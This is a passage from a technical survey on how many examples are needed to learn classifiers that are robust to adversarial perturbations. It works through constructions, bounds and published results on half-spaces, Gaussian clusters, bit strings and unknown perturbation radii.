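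The smaller number b(r) does govern something, namely how many of the examples need labels. In the example on the line, the position of a data point already determines its label. The learner needs data only to find out which side of each boundary point D uses, and unlabelled points show this just as well. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, turned this observation into a general method for the realizable setting:

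1. Use a small labelled sample to learn a classifier with low ordinary error. Up to logarithmic factors, (b(r) + log(1/δ))/ε labels are enough, even if d is infinite.
2. Let this classifier label a larger unlabelled sample, about as large as the labelled sample that a fully supervised robust learner would need.
3. Run a robust learner on the result.

If b(r) = 0 and s(r) = n, a fully supervised learner needs at least order n labels, while this method needs a constant number. In the agnostic setting, the method uses order b(r)/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, but guarantees only that the robust risk is at most 3·opt(r) + ε. Reaching opt(r) + ε takes at least order s(r)/ε² labels, however many unlabelled points are available.

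### Half-spaces and the margin

For half-spaces through the origin and Euclidean balls, b(r) equals the classical fat-shattering dimension, at scale r, of the scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. A class of scores fat-shatters a set of points at scale r if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every labelling of the points, some score is at least r above the level at each point labelled 1 and at least r below it at each of the others. For linear scores, all the levels can be 0.

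Suppose the data lie within distance R of the origin and half-spaces shatter the balls around k of them. Write the labels as yᵢ = +1 or −1. For every labelling there is a unit vector w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ r for all i. Adding up these k inequalities gives

k·r ≤ w·(Σyᵢxᵢ) ≤ ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖.

If the signs are random, the squared length on the right is Σ‖xᵢ‖² on average, which is at most kR². Some choice of signs therefore gives k·r ≤ √k·R, and hence k ≤ (R/r)². Points at distance R from the origin in perpendicular directions attain this value, if the space has enough dimensions. With R = 1, the limit is 100 at r = 0.1 and 4 at r = 0.5. (These values are exact for open balls. With closed balls the limit must be strictly above k, which leaves 99 and 3, because at equality the balls touch the boundary, where every half-space gives the label 1.)

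Ordinary error has a matching upper bound. The perceptron algorithm starts with w = 0. Whenever it misclassifies a point, it adds the point to w if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1. If some unit vector classifies all the data with margin r, each mistake moves w by at least r in that vector's direction and increases ‖w‖² by at most R². After M mistakes, M·r ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √M·R, which is the same inequality as above. The perceptron therefore makes at most (R/r)² mistakes on any sequence of such data, and order (R/r)²/ε examples are enough for an expected ordinary error of ε in any number of dimensions.

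It would be wrong to conclude that robust learning also becomes this cheap as r grows. The points above and below a line in the disc have a counterpart for half-spaces. Let e₀, …, eₚ₋₁ be perpendicular unit vectors, take a small α > 0, and set

zᵢ = αeᵢ, aᵢ = αeᵢ + re₀, cᵢ = αeᵢ − re₀, for i from 1 to p − 1.

For any labelling y, a slight tilt of the half-space with weight vector e₀, to w = e₀ + tΣyⱼeⱼ with small t > 0, labels every ball correctly. The score of aᵢ when yᵢ = +1, and minus the score of cᵢ when yᵢ = −1, is r + tα. The ball around the point gets the right label if this exceeds r‖w‖, which is at most r + r·t²(p − 1)/2. It does when t is small enough, because tα shrinks more slowly than t². So for every r < R, s(r) is at least p − 1 and a robust learner needs order p/ε examples. When r > R, every ball contains the origin and has points on both sides of every half-space's boundary,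 so no half-space is robust on any example.

With R = 1 and p = 1,000, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers b(r) from 99 to 3 but leaves s(r) at 999 or 1,000. The larger radius makes the ordinary error much easier to control, but not the robust error.

Tolerance removes the dependence on p. Suppose some half-space is robust at radius (1+γ)r, and we run the perceptron on the worst point of each ball of radius r instead of on the data point itself. These worst points still have margin γr and lie within R + r of the origin, so the perceptron makes at most ((R + r)/(γr))² mistakes. For R = 1 and γ = 0.5, that is 484 mistakes at r = 0.1 and 36 at r = 0.5. Here a larger radius reduces the number of examples needed, but it requires a stronger assumption about the data.

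For images at the usual radii, the margin gives no advantage. If the pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a root mean square of 0.5, a typical image is about 27.7 from the origin in Euclidean distance. At r = 0.5, (R/r)² is 3,072, the same as the number of pixel values.

### A class where the number falls and rises again

The number of examples needed can also depend on r less regularly. In the following construction, it falls, rises again and then drops to zero as r grows.

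The space consists of d copies of a four-point star, placed very far apart, and the adversary can use no other points. Each star has a centre x, a near point a at distance 1 from x, and two far points z₁ and z₀, each at distance 3 from x. The distance between any two outer points is the length of the route through x, so a is at distance 4 from each far point, and the far points are 6 apart. In the plane with the max norm, the points x = (0, 0), a = (−1, 0), z₁ = (3, 3) and z₀ = (3, −3) have exactly these distances.

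Each classifier in H gives x either label in each star, independently of the other stars, and gives the opposite label to a. Every classifier labels z₁ as 1 and z₀ as 0. H contains 2^d such classifiers and has VC dimension d.

| Radius r | Balls around x and a | Balls around z₁ and z₀ | b(r) | s(r) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | single points | single points | d | d | order d/ε |
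| 1 to below 3 | contain both x and a | single points | 0 | 0 | none |
| 3 to below 4 | contain both x and a | contain x but not a | 0 | d | order d/ε |
| 4 and above | contain both x and a | contain both x and a | 0 | 0 | none |

When r < 1, this is ordinary learning, and the learner has to find out the label of each centre. When r ≥ 1, the balls around x and a each contain both points, which always have opposite labels. In the realizable setting, D must therefore place all its probability on the far points, which every member of H labels correctly.

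At r = 3 the adversary can move both far points to x. The example (z₁, 1) then requires label 1 at x, and (z₀, 0) requires label 0. D may use either of them in each star, so a learner has to see an example from the star to know which label x needs. At r = 4 the balls around the far points also contain a. Every ball then contains two points with opposite labels, so no member of H is robust on any example and the learner needs no examples. The agnostic setting follows the same pattern with ε² in place of ε. Wherever the table has "none", all members of H have the same robust loss on every example, so the learner can pick any of them.

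Using stars of different sizes makes the robust shattering dimension rise and fall more times as r grows. If we add d copies that are ten times larger, the dimension is 2d below r = 1, d from 1 to 3, 2d from 3 to 4, d from 4 to 10, 0 from 10 to 30, d from 30 to 40, and 0 after that. It never exceeds its value at r = 0, which is the VC dimension of the enlarged class.

### Separated data without a hypothesis class

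An assumption about the distances between data points can also replace a hypothesis class. Suppose any two data points with different labels are at least 2(1+γ)r apart for some γ > 0. The learner outputs the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point.

Divide the region that contains the data into N cells, so that any two points in the same cell are less than 2γr apart. Suppose a test point x shares its cell with a training point x′, and the adversary moves x to z:

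1. The points x and x′ are less than 2γr apart, so they have the same label.
2. By the triangle inequality, z is less than r + 2γr away from x′.
3. Every training point with the other label is at least 2(1+γ)r from x, and hence at least r + 2γr from z.

The nearest training point to z therefore has the right label. The classifier can only fail on test points whose cell contains no training point. For any fixed set of cells with total probability above ε, the chance that m examples all miss it is at most e^(−εm), and there are 2^N sets of cells. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most ε once m reaches

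(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The smallest possible N is a covering number of the data region, which in p dimensions grows like (1/(γr))^p. If γ is fixed, doubling the radius divides the bound by about 2^p, but keeping γ fixed requires the data to be better separated as r grows. If the data stay the same and only r changes, the bound increases with r. Let S be half the smallest distance between points with different labels. Then γr = S − r, so the cells have to shrink as r approaches S.

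The table shows this for data in the unit square with Euclidean distance, where points with different labels are at least 0.42 apart, so S = 0.21. The cells are equal squares, and ε = δ = 0.01.

| Radius r | Upper limit on distances in a cell | Cells N | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 16 | about 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 49 | about 3,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 5,041 | about 350,000 |

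This growth affects every learner, not just nearest neighbours. Suppose the points above and below a line, as before, are each at vertical distance r from it. Points with different labels stay at least 2S apart if neighbouring positions on the line are 2√(S² − r²) apart. This spacing shrinks to zero as r approaches S, so the number of coin flips a learner must find out grows without limit, and the lower bound for robust shattering applies to every learner. At r = S, no positive tolerance remains.

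Lee-Ad Gottlieb, Aryeh Kontorovich and Robert Krauthgamer had earlier used the doubling dimension to bound the ordinary error of large-margin classifiers in general metric spaces. Their classifiers are signs of Lipschitz functions, whose values change by at most a constant times the distance between points. Large margins and ball-shaped perturbations involve the same geometry. If a function changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance and has absolute value at least 1 at a data point, its sign is constant on the open ball of radius r around that point. Such functions can fat-shatter a set of points at scale 1 exactly when the points are at least 2r apart, so the number of labels to learn is a packing number, which is also exponential in the dimension.

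Real images of different classes are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the max-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column follows from setting the smallest distance between training images of different classes equal to 2(1+γ)r.

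| Dataset | Usual attack radius r | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 2.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 17 |

The minimum for SVHN excludes three of the 73,257 training images, two of them duplicates with different labels and one very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and noisy images. These minima come from finite samples, so the full distribution may contain closer pairs, but such pairs must be rare.

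Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart. It assigns each point to the closer of the two classes. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data. They attributed the loss of accuracy seen in practice to current training methods, whose most robust networks did much better on training images than on test images.

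Building their classifier requires knowing where each class lies, and separation alone does not limit how much data this takes. For CIFAR-10, cells must be narrower than 0.212 − 0.062 = 0.15, so the range of each pixel value must be split into seven intervals. The cube of all possible images then has 7³⁰⁷² cells, a number with about 2,600 digits. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of this cube, so their covering number is smaller, but the measured distances do not show by how much.

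*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. In the distributions it uses, the sign of one coordinate always equals the label, so a linear classifier reaches perfect ordinary accuracy. The other coordinates also determine the label, but through an unknown function from a very large family, and learning that function takes far more data.

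### An exact characterisation

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) characterizes exactly, though not simply, which classes are learnable at a given radius. It extends the one-inclusion graph, the basis of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method for learning without an adversary.

The original graph is built from n points. Its vertices are the labellings of these points that members of H can produce, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single point. If a learner knows the labels of all points but one, and both labels are possible for the last, the two possible labellings are joined by an edge. Directing each edge towards one of its labellings specifies which label the learner predicts. The number of edges leaving a labelling is then the number of points the learner would get wrong if that labelling were correct and each point were left out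 in turn.

This breaks down with an adversary, because the learner sees z instead of the test point x. Different choices of z would lead to different graphs, and possibly to different predictions within one ball. The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including all possible data at once:

- **Vertices.** Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some member of H is robust.
- **Edges.** Two datasets are neighbours if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining ones, (x, 1) and (x′, 0), have balls that intersect. There is one edge for each point z in both balls.
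- **Directions.** The learner sees the n − 1 shared examples and z. The direction of the edge determines whether it labels z as 1 or 0.
- **Out-degree.** For each dataset, count the examples that have at least one outgoing edge. These are the examples on which the learner would make a robust error if they were left out.

If the edges can be directed so that every out-degree is at most q, the resulting learner has an expected robust risk of at most q/n after n − 1 examples. Directing them to minimise the largest out-degree gives a nearly optimal learner for any class and radius. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n examples.

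The corresponding dimension, g(r), is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph forces an out-degree of at least n/3, whatever the directions. Montasser and colleagues proved that H is robustly learnable exactly when g(r) is finite. In the realizable setting the number of examples is at least of order g(r)/ε and at most of order

(g(r)·log²(g(r)/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the star example, when r is between 1 and 3, the balls around examples with different labels never intersect, so the graph has no edges. When r is between 3 and 4, choosing z₁ or z₀ in each of the d stars gives 2^d datasets, each with d neighbours, one for every star. Every edge points away from one of its two datasets, so the average out-degree is d/2 and g(r) is at least d. The same argument shows that g(r) ≥ s(r) for every class.

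The optimal learner must be given the balls around all points. Montasser and colleagues used columns of three points to prove that this information can be essential. The top point always has label 1, the bottom point always has label 0, and the middle point can have either label. A secret coin flip for each column determines whether the adversary can move the top point or the bottom point to the middle. A learner given only the perturbation sets of its training examples has to guess in every column it has not seen, and its expected robust risk can be at least 1/6 for any sample size. A learner given all the perturbation sets needs no examples, because it can give each middle point the label of the point that the adversary can move there.

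RERM and votes of RERM outputs use only the balls around training points. The votes achieve the optimal rate for finite d, but the class in this example has infinite VC dimension. For the same reason, RERM over all classifiers may fail on separated data where nearest neighbours can succeed. RERM can fit the training balls and label everything else 0, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the distances from the test point to the training points.

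Montasser and colleagues could bound g(r) only by about d·d* or by the VC dimension of the robust loss class, up to logarithmic factors. They conjectured that g(r) is at most of order d, and Montasser proved this in 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote gives the explicit bound g(r) ≤ 180d at every radius. The vote makes at most 60d robust errors on left-out examples, so directing the edges by its predictions keeps every out-degree at most 60d, which is below n/3 for every n above 180d.

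The exact dimension is hard to use for particular classes. The graph can have infinitely many vertices and edges, as Ashtiani and colleagues pointed out, and checking that g(r) is large means considering every choice of directions. Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler candidate, the full-degree dimension. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset a neighbour for each of its n examples. At r = 0 it equals the VC dimension.

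Robust shattering is stricter because it requires a complete cube of 2ⁿ datasets. For n = 2 the cube is a square of four datasets, but the full-degree dimension also allows other structures, such as a ring of eight datasets in which the steps alternate between replacing the first example and replacing the second. A similar difference matters when there are many labels instead of two, because the dimension based on the looser structures then determines which classes are learnable and the one based on cubes does not.

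Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the full-degree dimension determines the number of examples for every class and every family of perturbation sets, up to factors that depend only on ε and δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed this conjecture as open in September 2026.

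## What changes when the data distribution is known?

The finding that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning applies only when each is measured on its own hardest distribution. Several researchers have instead fixed the distribution, or a narrow family of distributions, and found that an adversary can multiply the number of examples needed, sometimes exponentially.

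Their results are compatible with the general bound. Schmidt and colleagues chose data that are very easy to classify without an adversary, so the number of examples needed can increase when there is one. The exponential results use the exact-in-the-ball loss, which requires the classifier to give the moved point its own correct label rather than the label of the original point.

### Two Gaussian clusters

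Schmidt and colleagues studied two overlapping clusters in p-dimensional space. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the point x is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner knows everything except the vector θ, whose length is about √p, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times p^(1/4), so a single coordinate of x gives very little information about the label.

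Without an adversary, one example (x, y) is enough. The learner uses the half-space with weight vector w = yx, which is θ plus noise. On a new example (x′, y′), the score y′(w·x′) has an average of about p and a standard deviation of about σ²√p, which is also of order p because σ² is proportional to √p. For p = 10,000 and σ = 6.5, the average is about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, so the half-space misclassifies about 1% of new examples.

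If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, which is a ball in the max norm, it can lower the score by r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If w were θ itself, this sum would be about 8,000, and at r = 0.25 the adversary could lower the average score only from 10,000 to 8,000. But the weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels in the average score but not in the sum of absolute values, which is about 52,000. The adversary can then lower the score by about 13,000, which makes the average negative.

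Averaging yx over m examples divides the noise in each weight by √m, so the adversary's effect stays below p once m exceeds roughly 0.6·r²σ², which is of order r²√p. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of r²√p examples are enough for a robust risk of 1% at radii up to 1/4, if the constant in σ is small enough. One example still suffices when r is below p^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 for p = 10,000.

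They also proved that no learner can do much better, whatever classifier it outputs:

1. Draw θ at random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Let μ be the best estimate of θ from the sample, which is the average of yx multiplied by m/(σ² + m).
2. To someone who knows only the sample, a new point with label +1 has a Gaussian distribution around μ, and a new point with label −1 has the same distribution around −μ.
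3. If no coordinate of μ is larger than r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from the points with label +1 and add it to the others. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an expected robust risk of at least 1/2.
4. The coordinates of μ have variance m/(σ² + m), and the largest of p such coordinates is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations. It stays below r as long as m is at most about r²σ²/(2 ln p), which is of order r²√p/log p.

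At a fixed radius, robust learning takes at least on the order of √p/log p examples, while ordinary learning takes one. The attack shifts all points of a class by the same vector and does not depend on the classifier. The lower bound therefore also applies if nobody tampers with individual points but the cluster centres move by up to r per coordinate between training and use.

A small extension of this argument gives the exact dependence on r. If some coordinates of μ exceed r, the adversary can still move each of them towards zero by r. Let ν be what remains of μ. The two classes are then Gaussians around ν and −ν, and no classifier separates them better than the half-space with weight vector ν. No other attack of radius r gives this half-space a higher risk, so it is the best possible output. The table gives the approximate number of examples this learner needs for an average robust risk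 of 1%, with σ chosen so that one example is just enough at r = 0.

| Radius r | p = 10,000 | p = 1 million | p = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 16 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 41 | 217 |

These numbers are far smaller than the distribution-free bound. Half-spaces have VC dimension p + 1, so for p = 1 million and a risk of 1%, the bound is of order 100 million examples at every radius. On the hardest distribution, even learning without an adversary takes that many. Learning the Gaussian clusters takes one example without an adversary and 41 at r = 0.5, a 41-fold increase that is still far below the worst case. Schmidt and colleagues asked in 2018 whether order p examples are enough for half-spaces with an adversary, and Cullina and colleagues proved the same year that they are.

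The increase also depends on the kind of classifier. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order p^(−1/4). One example is again enough without an adversary, but a learner restricted to half-spaces needs at least order r²p/log p examples to learn robustly, and no half-space has a small robust risk when r > 3τ. Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any perturbation with r < 1, so one example is then enough for robust learning too.

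Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble this second model. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of a network, it needed far fewer training images of digits to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs are not close to binary. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images of house numbers, and found that ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

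### Bit strings and the logarithmic threshold

In 2019 Gourdeau and colleagues asked how large the radius r can be while the number of examples needed stays polynomial in n, the number of bits. They used the exact-in-the-ball loss and measured perturbations by Hamming distance, so the adversary may flip up to r bits. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings, the limit on r is of order log n.

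They had to restrict the distribution because targets that agree on all the data can disagree nearby, as in the earlier example with two thresholds. They proved that, under this loss, no nontrivial class is learnable from polynomially many examples on every distribution, even at r = 1.

On uniform strings, the difficulty comes from targets that almost never output 1. Take two conjunctions of 2r bits each, with no bit in common, and let a coin flip decide which is the target:

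1. A random string satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2^(−2r) = 4^(−r). If m is at most about 0.35·4^r, there is at least a 50% chance that both conjunctions label the whole sample 0. The learner then has no information about the coin flip.
2. At least half of all strings have r or more of the second conjunction's bits switched on. The adversary can switch on the rest with at most r flips. The second conjunction then outputs 1, while the first almost always still outputs 0.
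3. Whatever the learner's classifier predicts for the new string, it is wrong for one of the two targets. The expected risk is therefore at least about 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8.

For strings of 100 bits, reducing the risk below this level takes more than 350 examples at r = 5, 360,000 at r = 10 and 380 billion at r = 20. Without an adversary, about 7,400 examples are enough for a risk of 1% with 99% confidence on any distribution. At r = log₂ n, 4^r equals n², which is polynomial in n. If r grows faster than log n, 4^r grows faster than every polynomial in n.

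*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) states this lower bound as 2^(κr) for any κ < 2 and sufficiently large n. The bound also holds for every larger class, such as decision lists or half-spaces, because such a class contains the same two targets.

Below the threshold, FIND-S succeeds, which drops every bit that is 0 in some string with label 1. The proof by Gourdeau and colleagues distinguishes short targets from long ones:

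- **Short targets.** If the target has ℓ bits, a random string satisfies it and has a given unneeded bit switched off with probability 2^(−(ℓ+1)). About 2^(ℓ+1)·ln(n/δ) examples are enough to remove all unneeded bits. FIND-S then outputs the target itself, which has zero risk at every radius.
- **Long targets.** If the target has many more than r bits, hardly any string is within r flips of satisfying it. The output of FIND-S contains all the target's bits, so both are 0 on almost every ball, even if the output still has many unneeded bits.

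With n = 100, r = 5 and ε = 0.01, a target counts as long if it has at least 22 bits, because fewer than 1% of strings are within five flips of satisfying it. For targets with at most 21 bits, about 39 million examples are enough for 99% confidence. This is far above the lower bound of 350, so the theorem shows where the number of examples becomes superpolynomial but not how many a particular problem needs. For a fixed ε, if r is of order log n, the boundary between short and long targets can also be of order log n, which keeps 2^ℓ polynomial.

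The same proof covers log-Lipschitz distributions, where flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor. These include the uniform distribution and distributions with independent bits whose probabilities of being 1 are bounded away from 0 and 1. Later work found a threshold of the same order for decision lists. The threshold for half-spaces on bit strings was still open in 2022.

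The hard pair of targets becomes easy under the standard loss. A classifier that labels every string 0 errs only on strings with label 1, so its robust risk is 4^(−r), or about 0.1% at r = 5. The target itself has a robust risk of at least 1/2, because the adversary can change its output on at least half of all strings. Under the exact-in-the-ball loss, the target has zero risk and the constant classifier has a risk of at least 1/2. The exponential number of examples is therefore needed to find out where the correct label changes, which the standard loss does not require.

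### Asking for labels near the training points

If the learner needs to know the target at points the data rarely reach, asking about those points directly might help. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied two kinds of question.

With a local membership query, the learner asks for the correct label of any point within distance λ of a training example. For conjunctions that may also require bits to be 0, these queries do not change the threshold. On uniform strings with r between 2 and n/4, a learner limited to 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries still fails, whatever λ is. A given set of 2r bits has 2^(2r) possible conjunctions, one for each pattern of required values. Every string matches exactly one pattern, so the answer "0" rules out only one conjunction. For monotone conjunctions, by contrast, a learner with unrestricted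 queries can find the target in n queries by starting from the string of all ones, which every monotone conjunction labels 1, and switching off one bit at a time.

A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner proposes a classifier and a training point, then either learns that the classifier equals the target on the whole ball of radius λ around that point or receives a point in the ball where they differ. The benefit depends on how λ compares with r.

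If λ is smaller than r, learning can be impossible for some distributions. Suppose all the data lie at the string of all zeros, and the target is the conjunction of either the first r bits or the first r + 1 bits. Both conjunctions output 0 on every string with fewer than r ones, so the learner can't distinguish them with queries. But the adversary can change the first r bits to 1, and the two conjunctions disagree on the resulting string.

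If λ = r, on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples and equally many queries are enough to learn conjunctions on every distribution. The learner starts from the conjunction of all possible requirements, which outputs 0 everywhere. Every point that a query returns has correct label 1, so it rules out at least one requirement. There are 2n requirements, so the learner makes at most m + 2n queries for m examples. For n = 100, about 11,500 examples are enough for a risk of 1% with 99% confidence at any radius. Without queries, the same risk and confidence require at least 380 billion examples on uniform strings at r = 20.

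For half-spaces in p-dimensional space, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that on the order of (p³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for Euclidean balls, but the number of queries has no general limit. The answers to the queries can lie ever closer to the target's boundary, so each one may correct the classifier only slightly. The number of queries becomes finite if the adversary has limited precision, meaning it can use a point only if the classifier and the target are each constant on the ball of radius τ around it and disagree there. About B²/τ² queries per example are then enough if all perturbed points lie within distance B of the origin.

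The method needs someone to answer these queries. For images, an attack could search for points where the classifier might be wrong, and a person could check them. This makes the method a form of adversarial training with fresh labels.

### Why a small error region is close to almost every point

For other high-dimensional distributions, an exponential lower bound follows from geometry. Suppose a classifier of uniformly random 10,000-bit strings is wrong exactly on those with at least 5,117 ones, about 1% of them. About 99% of strings have at least 4,884 ones, so an adversary can turn any of these into an error with at most 233 flips, or 2.3% of the bits. So few flips are enough because the number of ones has a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50 and rarely differs from 5,000 by more than a few times that. Other error regions of the same probability are at least as easy to reach, by the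 isoperimetric inequality for bit strings.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended this reasoning to every space where probability is concentrated. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. In a concentrated space, α(b) is small even when b is much smaller than the typical distance between points. Suppose the error region E has probability greater than α(b):

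1. Let S be the set of points farther than b from E. If S had probability 1/2 or more, all but α(b) of the probability would lie within b of S. Since E has probability greater than α(b), some point of E would be among the points within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S.
2. More than half of the probability therefore lies within b of E. Applying the definition of α to this larger set shows that all but α(b′) of the probability lies within b + b′ of E.

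For a standard Gaussian in p dimensions with Euclidean distance, α(b) is at most e^(−b²/2) for every p. An error region of probability 1% is within distance 4.7 of at least 99% of points, while a typical point in 10,000 dimensions is at distance 100 from the origin. High-dimensional spheres and cubes are also concentrated, as are strings of independent symbols under the Hamming distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated.

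Concentration does not rule out robust classifiers, but it requires their ordinary risk to be extremely small. In the Gaussian case, an exact-in-the-ball risk below 1/2 at r = 5 requires an ordinary risk below about one in 3.5 million. Diochnos and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the number of examples in 2019. For half-spaces through the origin, the argument is as follows:

1. Given m, choose two half-spaces that disagree with probability 1/(100m). Their boundaries meet at a very small angle.
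2. With probability at least 99%, no training example falls where they disagree, so the sample looks the same for both targets.
3. The output is then wrong on at least half of the disagreement region for one of the targets. For at least one of the two, the ordinary risk is at least 1/(200m) with probability 0.495 or more.
4. If 1/(200m) exceeds e^(−r²/2), this error region is within r of more than half of all points.

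To get an exact-in-the-ball risk below 1/2 with probability above 0.505, a learner therefore needs at least e^(r²/2)/200 examples. In p = 10,000 dimensions, a radius of r = 10 is a tenth of a typical point's length, and the bound is 2.6 × 10¹⁹ examples. For an ordinary risk of ε = 1%, on the order of p/ε examples, about a million, are enough. If the radius is a fraction s of the typical length √p, the exponent is s²p/2, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with p for any fixed s.

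Diochnos and colleagues proved a bound of the same form, exponential in s² times the dimension, for a wide range of concentrated spaces. It holds even if the learner is allowed a risk of 0.9 and may fail 49% of the time. At least half of all half-spaces through the origin are this hard to learn, so the bound does not depend on a few unusual targets.

For bit strings, their general argument gives superpolynomial bounds only at radii of order √n times a logarithmic factor, and they asked where the exact threshold lies. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that the threshold for monotone conjunctions is much lower, at order log n. They used two targets that rarely disagree on the data, even though most strings are close to one on which the targets disagree.

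The exponential bound for half-spaces also depends on the loss. Under the standard loss, the target has a robust risk of almost 1 at r = 10, because nearly every point lies within 10 of the target's boundary. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a risk of 1/2, and by concentration no classifier can do noticeably better. More data would not change this, since even a learner that knew the target exactly would face the same limit. Diochnos and colleagues left open when a learner can achieve a low total risk under the standard loss, rather than just a risk close to the best in the class.

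The table sets these results beside the distribution-free bound, leaving out δ.

| Result | Loss | Distribution | Radius | Baseline without an adversary | Examples with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of RERM outputs (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | standard | hardest for the class, realizable | any | order d/ε on the hardest distribution | order d/ε |
| Gaussian clusters (Schmidt and colleagues) | standard | two Gaussians with unknown centres | fixed r up to 1/4, max norm | one example on the same distribution | between order √p/log p and order √p |
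| Monotone conjunctions (Gourdeau and colleagues) | exact in the ball | uniform bit strings | r flips, up to n/4 | at most order n/ε on any distribution | at least about 0.35·4^r |
| Half-spaces (Diochnos and colleagues) | exact in the ball | standard Gaussian | r in Euclidean distance | at most order p/ε on any distribution | at least e^(r²/2)/200 |

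## What if the right radius is not known?

Every bound so far takes the radius r as given, but in practice someone chooses it before training, usually by convention. Ashtiani and colleagues call the theory's focus on one kind of perturbation a major drawback. Tolerance helps when r is slightly uncertain, but the chosen radius may be off by a large factor, or the right radius may differ from one part of the data to another.

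An example from Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, has four equally likely points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The left pair is 0.2 apart and the right pair 1.1 apart, so no single radius suits both:

- **r = 0.05 is too small on the right.** A horizontal boundary at height 1 is perfectly robust, but it passes only 0.1 above (1, 0.9), where there is room for 0.55. The robust risk gives the learner no reason to move it.
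- **r = 0.5 is too large on the left.** The ball around each left point contains the other, so a classifier that is robust at one mislabels the other. The lowest robust risk is 1/4, and every classifier that attains it also has an ordinary error of 1/4. The boundary at height 1 makes no ordinary errors at all.

Whether a radius is too large depends on how much data lies near the boundary of the most accurate classifier. (Where there is no data, let this classifier give each point the label of the nearer class.) If the points within r of its boundary have probability at most ε, its robust risk exceeds its ordinary risk by at most ε. Since robust risk is never below ordinary risk, the most accurate classifier's robust risk is within ε of the lowest possible, and the most robust classifier's ordinary risk is within ε of the lowest possible. Chowdhury and Urner also constructed a distribution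 on the real line for which any radius above the largest r that meets this condition makes the two classifiers disagree on half of the data.

### Balls of unknown radius

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, by Lechner, Pathak and Urner, studies a learner that knows a family of possible perturbation sets but not which one the adversary will use. The learner's robust risk under the true set must be within ε of the best in H. Balls of unknown radius are the easy case because they are nested.

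In the realizable setting, the learner looks for the largest radius at which some member of H makes no robust errors on the sample, and outputs that member. Some member makes no errors at the true radius either, so the radius found is at least as large as the true one. A classifier that is right on the larger balls is also right on the smaller ones. (If there is no largest radius, adding certain limits of classifiers to H solves the problem without changing d.)

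This method is therefore an RERM for the true radius, although it does not identify that radius. For half-spaces and Euclidean balls, it is the hard-margin support vector machine, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. The earlier RERM bound for half-spaces, with v = p + 1, therefore applies to it.

For other classes, a single RERM may fail. Lechner and colleagues combined many RERMs using the 2019 compression scheme, which gave a bound of order d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε on the number of examples. The 2026 bound for bagging holds for any deterministic RERM, including the one used here, so order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. Not knowing the radius therefore does not change the order of the bound in the realizable setting.

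The agnostic setting is different. Lechner and colleagues give an example of a space with only three points, which we can place at 0, 1 and 2.5 on a line. D produces the point 0 with label 1 with probability 1/4, and the point 2.5 with label 0 with probability 3/4. Every member of H labels these two points correctly, so members of H can differ only in how they label the point 1.

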